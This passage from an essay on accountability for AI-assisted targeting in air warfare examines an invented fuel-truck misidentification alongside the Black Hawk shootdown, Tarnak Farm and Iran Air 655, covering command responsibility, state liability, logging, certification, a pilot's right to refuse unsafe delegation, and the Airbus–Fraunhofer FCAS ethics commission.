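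The two conditions don't settle every case. An air force could satisfy tracing on paper by naming a responsible officer and sending them on a course without checking what they learned. The conditions also don't specify how well the system must track human reasons. If the software spares 99 hospitals and endangers one, people can still disagree about whether it was under adequate human control.

### Why the pilot might take the blame

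The pilot is the easiest person to blame for the fuel truck. A recording shows the label on the screen, and the pilot could have objected at an identifiable moment but did not. The training images, by contrast, were chosen years earlier in an office.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technical system's reputation, even if they had limited control over the system. Her examples included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

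Ending the investigation by blaming the pilot for the truck would be unfair, and also dangerous because the next pilot would have the same software and the same ten seconds. A veto can make this worse, because the commander and the developer can both reply that the pilot was free to refuse. Without a veto, investigators would have to ask why the commander trusted the software.

But operators do not always take the blame, and sometimes they deserve it. American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures. A fair test is what the operator could realistically have done with the time and information available. Schmidt's lawyer described him much as Elish might describe an operator in a crumple zone, but Schmidt had several good alternatives. A controller had told him to hold fire, and he could have flown away. The pilot in the invented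 case, with six pairings, had far less control and very few alternatives.

### What command responsibility covers

In international criminal law, command responsibility can make a superior guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The main modern version is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Britain, France and Germany have joined the treaty, but the United States has not.

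The article applies when forces under a military commander's effective control commit crimes because the commander failed to control them properly. The commander must have known about the crimes, or had reason to know in the circumstances, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. For example, if a commander hears that a pilot is deliberately shooting at farm trucks and does nothing, and the pilot does it again, both the pilot and the commander may be guilty.

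The law can expect a commander to ask questions, give warnings and remove a dangerous pilot, because the commander and the pilot are both people. The pilot understands orders, can refuse criminal ones and may fear punishment. Colleagues notice what the pilot does and can report it.

This rule is hard to apply to software because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The pairing software had neither in the legal sense. The pilot honestly believed the truck was a launcher, so the pilot probably committed no war crime either. Without an underlying crime, the commander cannot be guilty under this rule, however careless the delegation was.

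The duty to punish makes no sense for software, although a commander can withdraw it from use. A commander is also less likely to hear about a fault in software than about a pilot's cruelty, which may be common knowledge in the squadron. A software problem with long pipes may appear only in test data that nobody at headquarters has read.

Commanders can still be guilty for their own actions. If engineers had told a commander that the software could not distinguish launchers from fuel trucks near towns, and the commander used it there anyway, a prosecutor might argue that the commander knowingly launched an indiscriminate attack. The case would be stronger if the software had hit two fuel trucks the week before.

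National military law is more useful than international criminal law for dealing with ordinary carelessness, because dereliction of duty does not require an intention to kill. Investigators could ask whether a competent commander would have read the certificate, and whether the ten-second veto left time for the checks that Article 57 requires. They could also ask the pilot whether it was reasonable to let the pairing stand without looking for more evidence. The findings could lead to a reprimand or a trial even if nobody had committed a war crime.

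### The developer, the certifier and the state

A developer who conceals a known fault may face penalties for fraud or breach of contract, but families of the dead may find it hard to win a lawsuit. After USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of people killed sued the US government and companies involved in the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the case, relying largely on a rule that protects the government from claims over combat. Other countries' courts may decide differently, but a commander should not assume that a lawsuit will expose a fault in the software.

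The certifier in the invented case did most of the job correctly by approving the software only for the conditions in which people had tested it. The weakness was in communicating that limit to the commander. The certifier could reasonably have done more if the limit was on page 90 of a technical report, but the commander would be much more answerable for missing it if it was displayed prominently on the first page. Either way, senior approval under a policy such as Directive 3000.09 would not relieve the commander of the duty to decide whether the software suited this mission.

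The state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A government can also pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655. State responsibility narrows the accountability gap because a family does not have to prove which engineer or officer made the mistake.

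However, money alone may not change how the next mission works, because taxpayers bear the cost and the people who set up the ten-second veto may never have to explain it. In a coalition, a French pilot might be using a German drone under a NATO order. The governments could then argue over which of them should pay, so they would do better to agree on that before the first flight.

### Keeping someone answerable

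Commanders can make responsibility much clearer before anything goes wrong, first by putting each delegation in writing. Besides the start, limits and end that a conditions-based authority needs, the order should name the holder and list what the holder may pass on to software. The order in the invented case let the pilot attack launchers, but it should have treated the ten-second veto as a separate permission that the commander had to justify.

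People can misunderstand an order even when it is written down. In 1994 the officer aboard the AWACS had written authority to stop the F-15s, yet a former air commander testified that the officer had none. A time limit also does not prevent a wrong attack in the first twenty minutes.

Engineers can build some of the limits into the software before take-off, such as refusing to pair a missile with any target within two kilometres of a hospital or outside the terrain for which the software was certified. Either limit would have saved the people near the fuel truck without depending on the pilot's attention. Somebody would also have to authorise any relaxation of the limit, which would identify who was responsible for the change. But these limits depend on an accurate map, and the Tarnak Farm planners had removed the range from theirs. A limit can also protect a real launcher parked beside a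 hospital.

A useful log would record what the pilot saw, including the image, the label and the other pairings on the screen, as well as the time available and the pilot's response. Without one, investigators have to rely on memory. On the day of the Black Hawk shootdown, the lead pilot said he had received a friendly reply on one electronic channel. Nine days later he said the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly. Logging should also start automatically. At Tarnak Farm, the F-16s' recorders came on only after the pilots had first reported the gunfire, so nobody knows the exact words of that report.

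The log should also record the software version and sensor data so that engineers can rerun the decision. The Air Force tested the F-15s' identification equipment and what remained of one helicopter's transponder, but could not explain why the pilots had not received proper replies. Learned software could be even harder to examine if someone has updated it since the accident.

A log can prove that an image was on the screen, but not that the pilot noticed or understood it. If pilots expect every log to become evidence against them, they may veto good recommendations to protect themselves, or say less about their mistakes. GAO explains that safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality because they often depend on the people involved to tell them what happened. The Air Force began a safety investigation into the Black Hawk shootdown, but replaced it with one that could give the public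 more information. An air force could keep separate records for learning and for discipline, but would find it hard to justify hiding the learning records from a bereaved family.

Certification can make somebody answer for the claim that software is ready for a particular use, but only if the certificate states the places, targets and workload that the tests covered. It cannot guarantee performance against a decoy or a type of truck that nobody tested. It may even encourage carelessness if everyone who sees the certificate assumes that the certifier has thought of everything.

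Training makes it fairer to hold a pilot responsible, because the pilot has had a chance to learn how the software fails. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force recertified all its AWACS crews within six months and improved its aircraft recognition training. But training can't give an overloaded pilot more time, and experience alone is a weak safeguard. Both pilots at Tarnak Farm had at least 3,000 hours of military flying, and Schmidt had taught at the Air Force's school for weapons instructors.

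**Refusing an unsafe delegation.** Soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders, but an order to supervise too much software is not plainly criminal, so an air force would have to create a right to refuse it. The pilot in the invented case could then have accepted the authority to attack launchers but declined to let attacks go ahead by default. The commander would have had to allow more time for a veto, require the pilot's consent or give the task to somebody else. A written record of the refusal would make it much harder to blame the pilot for a risk that the commander had insisted on taking.

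This right would depend heavily on how commanders reacted. After the officer aboard the AWACS called off the F-15s a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, several pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of air operations commended him, which probably did more to protect the next cautious officer than a rule would have. At Tarnak Farm, the mission crew commander was acting on a hunch when he refused to authorise an attack, and he was right. If commanders demanded proof of danger before accepting a refusal, officers would stop acting on such hunches.

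A right to refuse would not have helped a pilot who had never heard about the problem with long pipes. Such a right could also cost lives if a pilot refused a sound arrangement and a launcher then fired on a town. Air forces should expect pilots to give reasons for refusing, and should judge those reasons by what the pilot knew at the time.

### The Airbus and Fraunhofer commission

Industry has tried to address some of these questions while the technology is being developed. In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, set up an expert commission on the responsible use of technologies in the Future Combat Air System. Its members came from the German Air Force, universities, research institutes and foundations, and included specialists in social science and engineering design, according to Airbus' *Future Combat Air System (FCAS)*.

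This mix of members is sensible because each might notice a different problem with the fuel truck. An engineer might ask about the training images, a pilot about the ten seconds, and a lawyer about the hospital. Starting in 2019 was also sensible, since changing a cockpit design is much cheaper before anyone has built the aircraft.

The commission's effect is harder to establish. Airbus describes a design that builds on the commission's guidance, in which the AI analyses a situation and recommends an action, a human validates the recommendation, and the AI then automates the next steps. This is closer to requiring the pilot's consent than to giving the pilot a veto, so the fuel truck pairing would probably have lapsed if the pilot had not responded. But Airbus does not identify any feature that the commission added, removed or redesigned, and its engineers might have chosen human validation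 without the commission.

Marc Paskowski, who led Airbus's work on the combat cloud, promised that a responsible human operator would have full control "at all times and in all circumstances". His promise goes further than the design he was describing, in which the AI automates the rest of an attack once the pilot has validated it. After that, control depends on whether somebody is still watching the target and can call off the attack.

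Airbus could provide better evidence by publishing a few design decisions made before and after the commission's advice. For example, it could show that an early cockpit display gave only a label, that a commission member objected, and that the next version added an image and more time. The governments could then require those features in any cloud or aircraft that survives the collapse of the joint fighter. The commission can only advise, so the officers who buy the system and send it on missions would still have to answer for how they use it.
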